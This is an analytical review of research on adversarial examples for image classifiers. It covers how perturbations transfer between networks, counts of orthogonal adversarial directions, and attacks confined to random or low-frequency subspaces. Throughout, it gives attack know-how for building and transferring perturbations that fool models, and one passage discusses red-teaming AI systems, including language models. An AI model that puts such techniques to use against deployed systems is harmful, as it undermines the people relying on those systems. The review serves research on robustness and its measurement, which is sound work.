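Researchers disagree about how large c is between ordinary networks. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) reports that gradients were "somewhat correlated" between networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and much less correlated between two architectures. *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) reports a high correlation between independently trained CIFAR-10 models. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), which uses its own similarity measure, reports similarity near zero unless both classifiers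 were trained on perturbed images (adversarial training).

The 2026 paper also finds that attacks transfer better among these robust classifiers than between other pairs, while the 2017 paper found less transfer between two adversarially trained networks than between two ordinary ones. The relations allow either result because transfer depends on the product c²k_t. Adversarial training should lower k_t, because it makes the target harder to fool, but it may also raise c.

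### Models that read different parts of the input

Hooda and colleagues designed their detector of AI-generated images, D4, so that c would be zero. D4 splits an image into frequencies and divides them among n models. No two models receive the same frequency, so the dot product of any two models' gradients is zero. Under the strictest voting rule, D4 labels an image fake if even one model does, and an attacker has to fool all n. Lemma 3.1 of their paper gives the largest number of orthogonal perturbations that do this as

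k = min(⌊ε²(‖g₁‖² + … + ‖g_n‖²)/(γ₁ + … + γ_n)²⌋, d).

If the models have equal gradient norms and thresholds, this simplifies to ε²‖g‖²/(nγ²), which is 1/n of the dimension of each model alone. Four models with 44 directions each would share 11. For two models, this matches the second relation with c = 0.

*The achievable performance of convex demixing* (2013) extends the rule for random cones to any number of cones, which provides a check for larger n. For n equally wide circular cones, the rule implies that a common direction is likely once 1/α² is clearly greater than n. Lemma 3.1 starts to allow a common direction at about the same point.

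Lemma 3.1 is exact for near-identical models but only an upper bound in general. Its proof adds up the n models' requirements, so it requires only the total increase in loss to be large enough, not each model's increase. Suppose the budget is 1, two models each need their loss to rise by 1, and their gradients are orthogonal, with lengths 5 and 10. Individually, the models have 25 and 100 adversarial directions. The lemma gives 31 shared directions, more than the first model has. The true number comes from the shortest perturbation that fools both models. When the gradients are orthogonal, the reciprocal of the shared dimension is the sum of the reciprocals of the models' dimensions. Here 1/25 + 1/100 = 1/20, so the models share 20 directions. Hooda and colleagues try to keep D4's models near-identical by distributing the most influential frequencies evenly among them.

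Their companion lemma for the ℓ∞ norm gives a reduction by a factor of n², but an input with only two values is a counterexample. Suppose one model responds only to the first value and the other only to the second, with gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the budget and both thresholds are 1. By the lemma, the models can share no adversarial direction, yet (1, 1) is within the budget and fools both. An ℓ∞ budget limits each value separately, so an attacker can change both values by the full budget at once.

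### Directions that point away from the data

Real images fill only a small part of the space of possible images. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* reports that 153 of 784 directions account for 95% of the variance of MNIST images, and 216 of 3,072 do so for CIFAR-10. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, attribute much of the vulnerability of classifiers to the codimension, which is the difference between the dimension of the space and the dimension of the data. To be robust, a classifier must be correct throughout a tube of radius ε around the data. The tube has the full dimension of the space even if the data have very few dimensions, and training images provide little information about how to label most of it. The larger the codimension, the more directions lead off the data into parts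 of the tube where the classifier may be wrong.

This explains why there is room for many adversarial directions, but not why a network would be sensitive to them. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi explain the sensitivity of two-layer ReLU networks in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. In their setup, the training images lie in a linear subspace with ℓ fewer dimensions than the full space, and training changes only the first layer's weights. Each step of gradient descent adds multiples of training images to those weights. The images have no component orthogonal to the subspace, so the weights' components in the ℓ orthogonal directions keep their random starting values. These values give the trained network its large gradient orthogonal to the subspace.

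With standard starting weights, the squared length of this off-data gradient is at least aℓ/(2d), where a is the share of hidden units active at the image. By Lemma 1, k is proportional to the squared length of the whole gradient, so a larger codimension raises k by lengthening the gradient.

The paper also proves that a single off-data direction can flip the label of any input in the subspace. The sign of the perturbation depends on the label, and its length depends on the input. The proof needs ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)log(m²d) for a network with m hidden units, which allows at most three hidden units for 784-pixel images. The paper calls this a limitation of the proof technique and reports similar effects in experiments with deeper networks.

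None of this predicts that two networks will share these directions. If each network's off-data weights are still at their own random starting values, their off-data gradients are independent, with a typical cosine of only ±1/√ℓ. Off-data sensitivity could even make transfer harder. Suppose that two networks' gradients lie entirely within the data subspace, with a cosine of 0.8, and that each network has 16 adversarial directions. They share 14 directions by the second relation, and an attacker can build a set of 10 on one network that transfers on average by the third. If each network also has an off-data gradient twice as long as its gradient within the subspace, and the two off-data gradients are orthogonal, each network's dimension rises to 80 and the number of shared directions to 46. But the cosine between the full gradients falls to 0.16, and the largest set an attacker can build on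 the source that transfers on average shrinks to 2. A one-step attack also raises the target's loss less than half as much as before, because most of the perturbation lies in off-data directions to which only the source is sensitive.

In this example, the number of adversarial dimensions in each model and the number they share both grow, while transfer gets worse. Larger adversarial subspaces therefore do not always make transfer easier, even when every loss is linear and the two models are equally fragile.

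Ordinary training may still change the off-data weights. Weight decay, a common technique, shrinks all weights slightly at every step, including the off-data ones. With a learning rate of 0.1, weight decay of 0.0005 and 50,000 steps, about 8% of their starting size would remain. The theorems also assume plain or stochastic gradient descent. The popular Adam optimiser rescales each weight's update separately, which can move weights out of the data subspace, possibly in similar directions for two networks trained on similar data.

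*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) also attributes adversarial perturbations to directions off the data. It names transfer between classifiers as the main open problem and expresses the hope that the common shape of the data will help explain it.

### Alignment that comes from the data

All linear classifiers that separate the same two-class training set without error share an adversarial direction, determined by the training data alone. Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018) proved this in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*. The direction comes from the classifier with the largest margin, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training point. Moving any training point far enough straight towards that boundary makes every one of these classifiers misclassify it.

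The proof uses the fact that the largest-margin classifier's weight vector w* is a weighted sum of training points, with positive weights for one class and negative weights for the other. Any separator with weight vector w puts the two classes on opposite sides, so every term contributes positively to the dot product w·w*. The same calculation shows that if both weight vectors have length 1, the cosine between them is at least the separator's margin divided by the largest margin.

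A separator with half the largest margin therefore has a cosine of at least 0.5 with w*, which puts it within 60 degrees of w*. But two such separators on opposite sides of w* could be as much as 120 degrees apart. An attack that follows one separator's gradient could then make the other more confident in the correct label, even though the direction of w* fools both. Charles and colleagues proved similar results for classifiers trained on separate samples from the same source, and for a restricted class of two-layer ReLU networks. These theorems set no limit on the length of an adversarial perturbation, so they don't show that the shared perturbation is small.

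Tramèr and colleagues perturbed MNIST images without using any model. They shifted each 3 or 7 towards the other class by an ℓ2 length of 4, along the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear classifier, from 99.3% to 51% for a quadratic one, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional one. The perturbed digits were still easy to read, though some had a faint "ghost" of the other digit. All four models were thus sensitive to a direction that is a property of the data, though the convolutional network was much less so.

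Training can align two networks' gradients almost immediately. *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (BenShmuel, 2022) trained two fully connected networks, with different random starting weights and different images, to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. Before training, their adversarial directions were nearly 90 degrees apart on average. After one step on 128 images each, the average angle was below 40 degrees, although both networks' accuracy was still at chance (50%). The alignment must have come from the weight updates, since the starting weights were independent. In a separate experiment with plain gradient descent and batches of 30 images, the first-layer updates of two networks were on average about 74 degrees apart, compared with about 89 expected by chance. The effect was larger with Adam, whose first steps are bigger.

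BenShmuel counted, for example, an angle of 140 degrees as 40, so the averages mix gradients that point the same way with gradients that point in opposite directions. Only gradients that point the same way help an attacker. An average angle below 40 degrees therefore doesn't establish that c is at least 0.77, and the first relation can't predict transfer from it.

### Shared subspaces of sensitive directions

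*Information-Geometric Inverse Distillation for Enhancing Adversarial Transferability* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) derives a shared subspace from the assumption that both models approximate the same ideal classifier. It uses a model's Fisher matrix F at an image, where vᵀFv measures how strongly a short step v changes the model's predicted probabilities. The predictions are most sensitive to steps along the leading eigenvectors of F, and the first q of these span the model's "dominant Fisher subspace". With C classes, F has at most C − 1 non-zero eigenvalues, so a classifier of the ten digits has at most nine sensitive directions in this sense, even if its adversarial dimension is 44.

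The result depends on two assumptions. First, both models' predicted probabilities at the image, and the derivatives of those probabilities with respect to the pixels, must be close to those of a common reference classifier. Second, the reference classifier must have an eigengap, a clear drop from the qth eigenvalue of its Fisher matrix to the next, since otherwise a small change in the model could swap one leading direction for another.

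Wu and colleagues proved a lower bound on the overlap between the two models' dominant subspaces, measured as the average squared cosine of their principal angles. The overlap is 1 when the subspaces coincide. Let G be the eigengap, and let ξ be the paper's bound on how far each model's Fisher matrix is from the reference, taken here to be equal for both models. The overlap is then at least 1 − r², where r = 2ξ/(G − ξ). If ξ is a tenth of G, the overlap is at least 0.95. If ξ reaches a third of G, r is 1 and the lower bound falls to 0, so the theorem no longer guarantees any overlap.

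The closeness assumption is strict. The bound ξ depends on the smallest probability that the models assign to any class, which can't exceed 0.001 in a thousand-class problem. The paper's definitions imply that ξ stays below a third of G only if every class probability is within about 0.0003 of the reference. The models' pixel derivatives must also be close to the reference, so the theorem assumes much of the gradient alignment that a theory of transfer has to explain. The theorem does show how that similarity carries over to whole subspaces.

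Even a perfect overlap would not guarantee transfer. F gives the same value for v and −v, so two models can be equally sensitive to a direction even if a step along it makes one misclassify the image and the other more confident in the right answer. Wu and colleagues therefore prove a separate condition for transfer. The source's perturbation must point the same way as the target's gradient within the shared subspace, and the target's gradient must not change too quickly along the path. When both vectors lie in the shared subspace, a perturbation of length s raises the wrong class's score relative to the right one by at least cs‖g‖ − βs²/2. Here g is the gradient of that score difference, c is the cosine between g and the perturbation, and β limits how quickly g can change. Without the βs²/2 term, this is the same condition on the cosine as in the first relation.

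## Experiments that count directions image by image

Tramèr and colleagues published the first counts of adversarial directions at single images in 2017, and later writers still quote their figure of about 25 shared dimensions. They got this figure from two fully connected networks trained on MNIST, a two-layer source and a deeper target of the same design, with 300 units in each hidden layer. For each image, they built GAAS sets on the source with an ℓ2 budget of 5 and tested each perturbation on both networks.

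### The counts

An average of 44.28 orthogonal perturbations per image fooled the source model, and 24.87 of these also fooled the target model. For the most vulnerable images, more than 200 fooled the source model.

A budget of 5 is large for MNIST. Spread evenly over the 784 pixels, it changes each pixel by 0.18, or about 46 steps on a 256-level brightness scale. In another experiment in the same paper, moving a digit a distance of about 4 towards the nearest test image of a different class was enough, on average, to change its label under a logistic regression model.

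The researchers repeated the count on two convolutional networks and found an average of 15.18 directions on the source, of which 2.24 fooled the target. The one-step attack also transferred less often between these networks than between the fully connected pair (69% versus 94%).

This comparison is limited evidence for Tramèr and colleagues' expectation that larger sets share more directions, because it covers only two pairs of networks, which differ in architecture and probably in how easy each network is to fool. The share of directions that transferred also fell, from 56% to about 15%. If the number of shared directions depended only on the size of the source's set, it should have fallen roughly in proportion, to eight or nine. The further drop to 2.24 suggests that the convolutional networks' gradients were less well aligned, or that the target was harder to fool. The number may also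 vary a lot between images, since an average of 2.24 could come from a few images with dozens of shared directions and many with none.

The alternative methods, which the section on one model's directions described, found far fewer:

| Networks | Method | Transfer rate of a single perturbation | Directions that fool the source | Of these, directions that fool the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Second-order | 95% | 1.00 | 0.95 |
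| Fully connected | Convex programs | 17% | 2.58 | 0.45 |
| Fully connected | GAAS | 94% | 44.28 | 24.87 |
| Convolutional | GAAS | 69% | 15.18 | 2.24 |

The single perturbation in GAAS is the ordinary one-step attack along the gradient, so its transfer rate is much higher than the share of the 44 directions that transferred.

On nearly the same networks, the convex programs found more than twice as many directions as the second-order method but fewer than half as many that transferred. They succeeded on 93% of the images and found 47 directions for the most vulnerable one, but for 70% of the images none of their perturbations fooled the target. This is likely because the programs search only within one linear region, so their solutions may cross the source's boundary by too little to cross a second network's boundary that is slightly further away.

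On the DREBIN malware data, where each perturbation could flip at most 10 of an app's 1,000 features, Tramèr and colleagues found 42 independent perturbations per app on average, of which 22 also fooled the target model. Flipping 10 features at random did not raise the error rate.

### Random points in the span

Tramèr and colleagues also tested whether combinations of their directions were adversarial. They sampled random perturbations of length 5 from the span of the directions found at each image. For the fully connected pair, 99% of the samples fooled the source model and 89% fooled the target. For the convolutional pair, 80% fooled the source and 63% fooled the target.

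These figures are hard to reconcile with a linear loss. If the loss were linear, half of all random points in a span would lower it, so at most half could fool the model. If the set were also as large as the formula allows, each direction would raise the loss by only just enough to fool the source model, and a random point in the span would fool it about 16% of the time, whether the span had 15 dimensions or 44.

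The results for the convolutional target are also puzzling. Only about one in seven directions transferred to it when tested individually, but nearly two thirds of the random mixtures did.

Both puzzles disappear if the random mixtures had only positive weights. Suppose a GAAS set has k directions, each raising the loss by the same amount. An attacker multiplies them by weights a₁, …, a_k, none of them negative, adds them up and scales the result to the full budget. Under a linear loss, the mixture raises the loss by

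(a₁ + … + a_k) / √(a₁² + … + a_k²)

times as much as a single direction. For positive weights this ratio is never below 1, so every such mixture fools the source if the single directions do. With equal weights it reaches √k, and the mixture is the one-step attack itself.

In the earlier four-pixel example, with gradient (4, 2, 2, 1), each of the four directions raised the loss by 2.5. Mixing them equally and scaling the result to length 1 gives (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2), which points along the gradient and raises the loss by 5. Reversing two of the four before mixing gives a direction that leaves the loss unchanged.

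Unequal weights work almost as well. If an attacker draws 44 weights at random between 0 and 1, the mixture typically has a cosine of about 0.87 with the source's gradient, while each direction alone has a cosine of 0.15. The mixture aligns better because the components at right angles to the gradient largely cancel.

The same cancellation helps on the target. If the two models' gradients have a cosine of c, a single direction from a set of 15 has an average cosine of 0.26c with the target's gradient, while a positive mixture has about 0.87c. Such a mixture should transfer nearly as well as the one-step attack, and the measured rates are close: 89% against 94% for the fully connected pair, and 63% against 69% for the convolutional one. (The comparison is rough, because the one-step rates count only perturbations that fool the source.)

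The paper doesn't say how the researchers drew the weights, whether they allowed negative ones, how many samples they took per image, or how they treated images where they had found no directions. If they did sample the whole span evenly, a 99% success rate would mean that moving either way along almost any line in it fools the source, which requires a loss that curves strongly upward. Positive weights are the simpler explanation, because the researchers' second-order experiment found little curvature at the images, although it used a smoothed version of the network.

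On that reading, the test supports a weaker conclusion than the paper draws. The region between the orthogonal directions is filled with adversarial perturbations, as expected if they form a cone around the gradient. But most of the samples would lie close to the gradient, where the one-step attack had already shown the networks to be weak, so the test would provide little evidence about the rest of the 44-dimensional span.

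### A check against the distance to the boundary

Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far images lie from a network's decision boundary, the surface where its label changes. If the loss is linear, k is the square of the ratio of the budget to that distance, so these measurements can be used to check the counts.

They moved each test image in a straight line, in steps of 0.05, until the model's label for it changed. They did this in three directions: towards an adversarial example, towards the nearest test image of another class, and towards a random point that the model put in another class. For most pairs of models and all three directions, the two models' boundaries were closer to each other than to the image. For logistic regression on MNIST, for example, the boundary in the direction of the nearest other-class image was about 4 from the starting image, and other models' boundaries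 were within 1 of that boundary. Attacks made on a support vector machine were an exception, with much larger gaps.

For an undefended neural network, the average distance to the decision boundary in the adversarial direction was 1.64, and a second undefended network's boundary was 0.32 from the first on average. A one-step attack of length 5 moves an image about three times as far as necessary to cross the source network's boundary, so it usually crosses the target's boundary too. The directions in a full GAAS set don't have this extra margin, which explains why only 56% of them transferred, compared with 94% for the one-step attack.

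The distance of 1.64 also predicts k. If the boundary were flat, an image at that distance would have (5/1.64)², or about 9, orthogonal adversarial directions. The measured average is 44, nearly five times as many. A flat boundary would have to be only 0.75 from the image to allow 44.

Tramèr and colleagues also found more shared directions, 25, than the third relation in the previous section predicts. If the boundaries differ by 0.32 on average, the target's average distance along the source's attack must lie between 1.32 and 1.96. By that relation, an attacker could then build between 6 and 14 directions on the source and expect them to transfer on average.

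Part of the gap must come from averaging. Because k depends on the inverse square of the distance, the images nearest the boundary contribute far more to the average count than to the average distance. Suppose 40% of images lie 0.5 from the boundary and 60% lie 2.4 from it. Each image in the first group has 100 directions and each in the second has 4, so the average count is 42 even though the average distance is 1.64. A wide enough spread of distances could explain the whole discrepancy. The counts above 200 show that the distances did vary, since a flat boundary would have to be within about 0.35 of those images.

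The networks may also have differed. The GAAS source was a two-layer variant of the design the researchers used for the distance measurements, and a shallower network could have had closer boundaries.

Another possible explanation is the number of classes. MNIST has ten, so nine boundaries can surround an image, and the loss gradient doesn't always point towards the nearest one. The shortest distance to a boundary may therefore be less than 1.64. Directions that cross another class's boundary by chance explain very little, however. Reaching a flat boundary 1.64 away with a budget of 5 takes a cosine of at least 0.33 with the line straight to it, but in 784 dimensions the part of a GAAS direction at right angles to the gradient typically has a cosine of only about ±0.036 with any other fixed direction.

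Curvature could matter more. A step along one direction in a set of 44 moves the image only 0.75 along the gradient and 4.9 at right angles to it. The sideways movement has no effect on a linear loss, but it may affect a real network's loss. If the decision boundary bends towards the image, moving sideways brings the image closer to it.

Clipping pixel values has a similar effect, because it lets a perturbation only brighten black pixels and darken white ones. If each perturbation's changes are spread evenly over the pixels and vary like random noise, clipping gives all of them a common component of length 1.8, which reduces the contrast between the digit and its background. Two perturbations that started at right angles would end up about 78 degrees apart. If the network is sensitive to the loss of contrast, this component could help many of the perturbations succeed.

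The averages can't distinguish between these explanations. Plotting each image's count against its distance from the same network's boundary would show how much of the gap is due to averaging. Any remaining gap would be evidence against the linear formula.

### Searching for the nearest boundary again and again

In *The Geometry of Adversarial Subspaces* (2021), Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues let the perturbation size vary instead of fixing a budget. They found the smallest perturbation that moves an image to the decision boundary, then the smallest such perturbation orthogonal to the first, then the smallest orthogonal to both, and so on. They called the span of these directions the adversarial subspace.

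With two classes and a flat boundary, this search would stop after one step, because every direction orthogonal to the first runs parallel to the boundary. A linear classifier with ten classes has up to nine flat boundaries around each image, so the search could find up to nine directions. After that, no remaining direction would change the difference between any two class scores.

In the networks, by contrast, Paiton and colleagues found that the boundary stayed close to the image throughout a large subspace, and that its distance from the image grew smoothly, and less than proportionally, as they added directions. The boundary was also more curved within the adversarial subspace than within a random subspace of the same dimension. This is direct evidence that curvature contributes to the number of adversarial directions. GAAS can't provide such evidence because it spreads a single gradient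 over all its directions.

The second-order experiment of 2017 found only one direction per image, but it extrapolated from the gradient and curvature of the loss at the original image, while Paiton and colleagues searched for the boundary itself. Both results can be correct, because a network can be nearly linear close to an image and still have a boundary that bends further out.

A curve of distances also depends less on the experimenter's choices than a single count does. For any chosen budget, the curve shows how many successive directions reach the boundary within it, and that number is a lower bound on the adversarial dimension at that budget. The bound may be far below the true value, because the search uses up the most effective direction first.

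Adversarial training moved the boundary further away within these subspaces, made it less curved, and changed which classes lay nearest. These results each concern a single model, so they don't show whether two networks have the same successive directions.

### Later counts

Few published studies repeat the GAAS count. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues applied their ℓ∞ version of the method to ImageNet networks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) applied that version to ensembles, which are groups of networks that classify an image together. It compared two ensembles of small convolutional networks, one trained normally and one trained so that its members' gradients point in different directions, and found fewer orthogonal adversarial directions in the second.

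That comparison tested sets of a few fixed sizes, which the paper lists as 4, 25, 36 and 64. The 25 must be an error or come from another construction, because no regular Hadamard matrix of order 25 exists. Tests at fixed sizes can be used to rank two ensembles, but not to calculate an average per image to compare with 44.28.

*How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) also studies individual images, but it proposes a different measure, adversarial sparsity, which it distinguishes from an estimate of dimension. It describes its approach as close in principle to that of Tramèr and colleagues.

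There is no known GAAS count for a vision transformer. These models, which process an image as a sequence of patches, have been among the leading image classifiers since the early 2020s. The linear formula applies to them as to any model with a gradient, but it can't give a number without measured gradients, margins and success rates. The well-known averages of 44 and 25 come from one pair of small networks, tested on one set of handwritten digits at one large perturbation budget.

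### How 25 became a general figure

Tramèr and colleagues write in their 2017 abstract that adversarial examples "span a contiguous subspace of large (~25) dimensionality", without naming a dataset, a network or a perturbation budget. Their introduction connects the number to two fully connected MNIST networks. Even so, the abstract's wording suggests that 25 is the dimension of one model's adversarial subspace, when it is the average number of directions that transferred from one network to the other. The source network alone had 44 adversarial directions, and the convolutional pair shared only about 2.

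Later summaries also omitted the conditions. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* reports that many orthogonal adversarial directions were found and that "a large percentage" of them transferred. This is true of the fully connected pair but not of the convolutional pair.

Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, write that transferable adversarial examples "may span a contiguous subspace" of about 25 dimensions, again without giving a dataset or perturbation budget. They use this figure to argue that testing a system against every attack that might transfer to it is infeasible. They propose instead attacking the system from several substitute models, some similar to it and some not. They measure similarity by centred kernel alignment, a score from 0 to 1 that compares how two networks' internal activations respond to the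 same inputs. The proposal uses this score as a stand-in for subspace overlap and never measures a subspace, so it doesn't depend on the figure of 25.

Cox (2026) relies more heavily on the number in a May 2026 newsletter post, *AI Red Teaming Has A Subspace Solution*, which defends "the twenty-five dimensional adversarial subspace" against security practitioners who had asked for proof. She attributes the claim to the 2017 researchers, reproduces their description of GAAS as the mathematics behind it, and says that her method of testing with substitute models can map the adversarial subspaces of any AI system, including language models.

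The figure of 25 is an experimental average, and the same experimenters obtained an average of 2 when they changed the networks. In the mathematics of GAAS, Lemma 1 gives 25 only when the required alignment is about 0.2.

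## Experiments that confine the attack to a chosen subspace

An alternative to counting the fooling directions at an image is to fix a subspace, let an attacker choose the best perturbation inside it, and record how often that perturbation fools the model. In practice, some attackers face a similar restriction because they can alter only part of an input, and others prefer a smaller space because they search by trial and error.

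### How much of the gradient a random subspace contains

If the loss is linear, the best perturbation within a subspace points along the gradient's projection onto that subspace. If the projection is half as long as the gradient, the loss rises half as fast, so the perturbation must be twice as long to have the same effect. An attack with an ℓ2 budget therefore succeeds if the projection is at least α times as long as the gradient, where α is the required alignment.

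A symmetry argument gives the typical fraction of the gradient's length that lies in a random subspace. The squares of the d entries of a unit vector along the gradient add up to 1. In randomly rotated axes, each square averages 1/d, so any m of them add up to m/d on average. A random m-dimensional subspace therefore contains about √(m/d) of the gradient's length, and the smallest fooling perturbation inside it is about √(d/m) times as long as the smallest one overall.

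Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved this for linear classifiers in *Robustness of classifiers*, with explicit error bounds. For a thousand classes, 150,528 pixel values and a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions, their theorem implies that, with a probability of at least 95%, the attacker needs a perturbation between 9.2 and 11 times as long as when all dimensions are available. With a single random direction, the factor is about 390.

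Fawzi and colleagues' proof for curved boundaries needs the boundary to be nearly flat. For a subspace with 1% of the dimensions, a ball with a radius at least 500 times the image's distance from the boundary must fit against the boundary at each point, on both sides. They couldn't measure this in high dimensions, but they tested the formula on four networks, two trained on small images and two on ImageNet. The subspaces ranged from a quarter of the dimensions down to a hundredth. Averaged over 1,000 images per network, the measured distance was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted one.

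That is much better agreement than for the GAAS counts, which were nearly five times what the flat-boundary formula predicted from the average distance to the boundary. One reason may be that Fawzi and colleagues compared the two distances image by image, so a wide spread of distances couldn't distort the result. Another may be that boundaries curve less within random subspaces than within adversarial ones, as Paiton and colleagues found.

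The same formula connects this design to the adversarial dimension k. A random subspace contains enough of the gradient once √(m/d) reaches α, at about m = d/k. For an MNIST image with 44 orthogonal fooling directions, that is about 18 of the 784 dimensions. The subspace dimension m and the adversarial dimension k measure different things, and the m an attacker needs falls as k rises.

### Trading budget against dimensions

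Godfrey and colleagues varied both the perturbation budget and the subspace dimension. They attacked a small convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet9 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. For each image they drew a new random subspace, usually by randomly choosing which pixel values the attacker could change. They then ran 16 steps of projected gradient descent, an attack that repeats small gradient steps and pulls the perturbation back whenever it exceeds the budget. For MNIST under the ℓ2 norm, they also tried random orthogonal directions that mix all the pixels and got similar results.

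Success depended almost entirely on one number,

ε(m/d)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

and p is the norm that limits the perturbation. For the ℓ2 norm q is also 2, which gives the square root of Fawzi and colleagues. For the ℓ∞ norm q is 1. The difference arises because the best ℓ∞ attack raises a linear loss in proportion to the sum of the absolute gradient entries, and a random tenth of the pixels has about a tenth of that sum.

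Suppose an attacker can change all 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture by up to 1/255. An attacker who can change only a random tenth of them should do about as well with a budget of 10/255. Under an ℓ2 budget, the second attacker would need only 3.2 times as much as the first. A larger budget can make up for having fewer values to change only up to a point, because pixel values must stay between 0 and 1.

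On the ImageNet network, success fell markedly only when the subspace had less than about a tenth of the input dimensions. That threshold depends on the attacker's budget. If success depends only on ε(m/d)^(1/q), an attacker with a larger ε can lose more dimensions before success starts to drop. The success rates also don't exclude the roughly 27% of images that this ResNet-50 misclassifies without any attack.

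The rule breaks down for the ℓ1 norm, which limits the sum of all the changes. For this norm 1/q is zero, so the formula would make the number of dimensions irrelevant. The best ℓ1 attack on a linear model uses the whole budget on the pixel with the largest gradient entry, so its effect within a subset of pixels depends on the largest entry in that subset. Assuming that the entries follow a normal distribution, Godfrey and colleagues estimated that a random tenth of MNIST's pixels keeps about 77% of the attack's effect, compared with 32% under ℓ2 and 10% under ℓ∞. In the experiments, success was nearly the same for all large subspaces. The estimate accounted reasonably well for the smallest subspaces but overcorrected for those of low to medium size. On the two larger datasets, success fell at the highest budgets, which suggests that the ℓ1 attack was working badly.

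The same rule holds for a linear two-class classifier when p is above 1, and Godfrey and colleagues think their results support the view that networks are vulnerable because they are locally linear. They did not test transfer between models.

### From a success rate to a minimum count

The success rate of attacks confined to a random subspace can put a minimum on the average adversarial dimension. It can't give the exact dimension, because each success finds only one fooling perturbation. For example, if an image's pixels are divided at random into ten equal groups, perturbations in different groups are orthogonal. If attacks confined to a random tenth of the pixels fool a model on 60% of the images it had classified correctly, then on average six of the ten groups contain a fooling perturbation, so the average adversarial dimension is at least 6 for that norm and budget.

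This argument doesn't assume a linear loss, but the minimum it gives may be far too low under an ℓ2 budget, where GAAS can find more directions by choosing them to suit the gradient. Neither this minimum nor k shows whether the directions are separate weaknesses.

### Viable subspaces

Some attacks that only query a model need relatively few dimensions. One of them, SimBA, fooled an ImageNet model more than 98.6% of the time while changing as few as 1,665 randomly chosen coordinates, according to *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* by Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert. The paper sets out to explain such results for any subspace, random or not.

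They call a subspace adversarially viable if, for at least a share 1 − δ of the images under attack, the gradient's projection onto the subspace has at least a fraction a of the gradient's length. (They write α for this fraction, but this report already uses α for the required alignment.) If the classifier is linear and a share p of the images lie within aε of the boundary, an attacker confined to such a subspace can fool the model on at least a share p − δ of the images. A similar bound, with aε/2 in place of aε, holds if the gradient changes slowly enough.

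Their lemma on random subspaces implies that a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space contains at least a fraction √(m/d) − t of the gradient's length, with a probability of at least 1 − 2e^(−t²d/2). For ImageNet images (d = 150,528), 1% of the dimensions and t = 0.01, the fraction is at least 0.09 with a probability of about 99.9%. In one worked case, the data are normally distributed, the classifier is linear with its boundary through the centre of the data, and the random subspace has √d dimensions, or 388 for ImageNet images. A perturbation within that subspace about 5% as long as a typical input then changes the predicted class of at least 68% of the inputs on one side of the boundary.

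An attacker who knows the gradients at many images can choose a better subspace. The attacker scales each gradient to length 1, multiplies it by its own transpose to get a matrix, and averages these matrices over the images. Dohmatob and colleagues call this average a covariance matrix. Its eigenvalues add up to 1, and each is the average share of the gradient's squared length along one eigenvector. Let s be the sum of the m largest eigenvalues. They prove that for any a below √s, the gradient's projection onto the span of the m leading eigenvectors has at least a fraction a of the gradient's length on all but at most (1 − s)/(1 − a²) of the images.

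If the ten leading eigenvectors account for 90% of the total, their span contains at least half the gradient's length on at least 87% of the images. A random subspace needs a quarter of all dimensions, or 37,632 for ImageNet, to contain half the length. Ten eigenvectors are enough because gradients at different images tend to lie in the same few directions, while a random subspace is chosen without regard to those directions.

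In experiments, success rates were always above the predicted minimum. Dohmatob and colleagues attacked a convolutional network that told 0s from 8s in MNIST, an adversarially trained version of it, and a ResNet on CIFAR-10, with perturbations confined to random subspaces of several sizes. They also computed the leading eigenvector from 1,000 images and used it as a universal perturbation on other images. Its eigenvalue was much larger than the rest, and the success rate rose quickly with the perturbation budget.

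These checks support the linear picture more than they support the theorems. The proofs for neural networks cover only those whose inner weights are random or have barely moved from their starting values, and the researchers acknowledge that the theory doesn't extend to fully trained networks. For the trained MNIST network, they calculated the minimum by assuming a constant gradient.

### Low-frequency subspaces

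The best-known subspace that an attacker can define without gradients consists of low-frequency patterns. The discrete cosine transform expresses an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradations of brightness to fine checkerboards. An attacker who uses only the broadest patterns works in the same subspace for every image and model.

In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) searched such subspaces for the smallest perturbation that would fool a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The table converts their average squared errors into lengths and compares them with the √(d/m) rule for random subspaces.

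| Dimensions | Success rate | Length relative to the unrestricted attack | Length expected in a random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,528 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 2,352 | 100% | 1.6 | 8 |
| 588 | 95.5% | 2.4 | 16 |
| 147 | 56% | 2.4 | 32 |

The length stops growing in the last row, probably because the attack succeeded only on the easier images. In the second row, the attack needed a perturbation 1.6 times as long as an unrestricted one. If the loss is linear, the 2,352 low-frequency dimensions therefore contain about 63% of the gradient's length, or 40% of its squared length. A random subspace would need about 60,000 dimensions to contain as much.

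Random noise also works better at low frequencies. Guo and colleagues found that noise from the 2,352-dimensional subspace fooled the network most often, and noise from the full space least often. This helps attackers who can't compute gradients and must try random directions. *QEBA* (2020) adopted the idea on the grounds that low frequencies hold most of an image's critical information, including gradient information. *GSBAᴷ* (2025) still uses it, with 9,408 dimensions.

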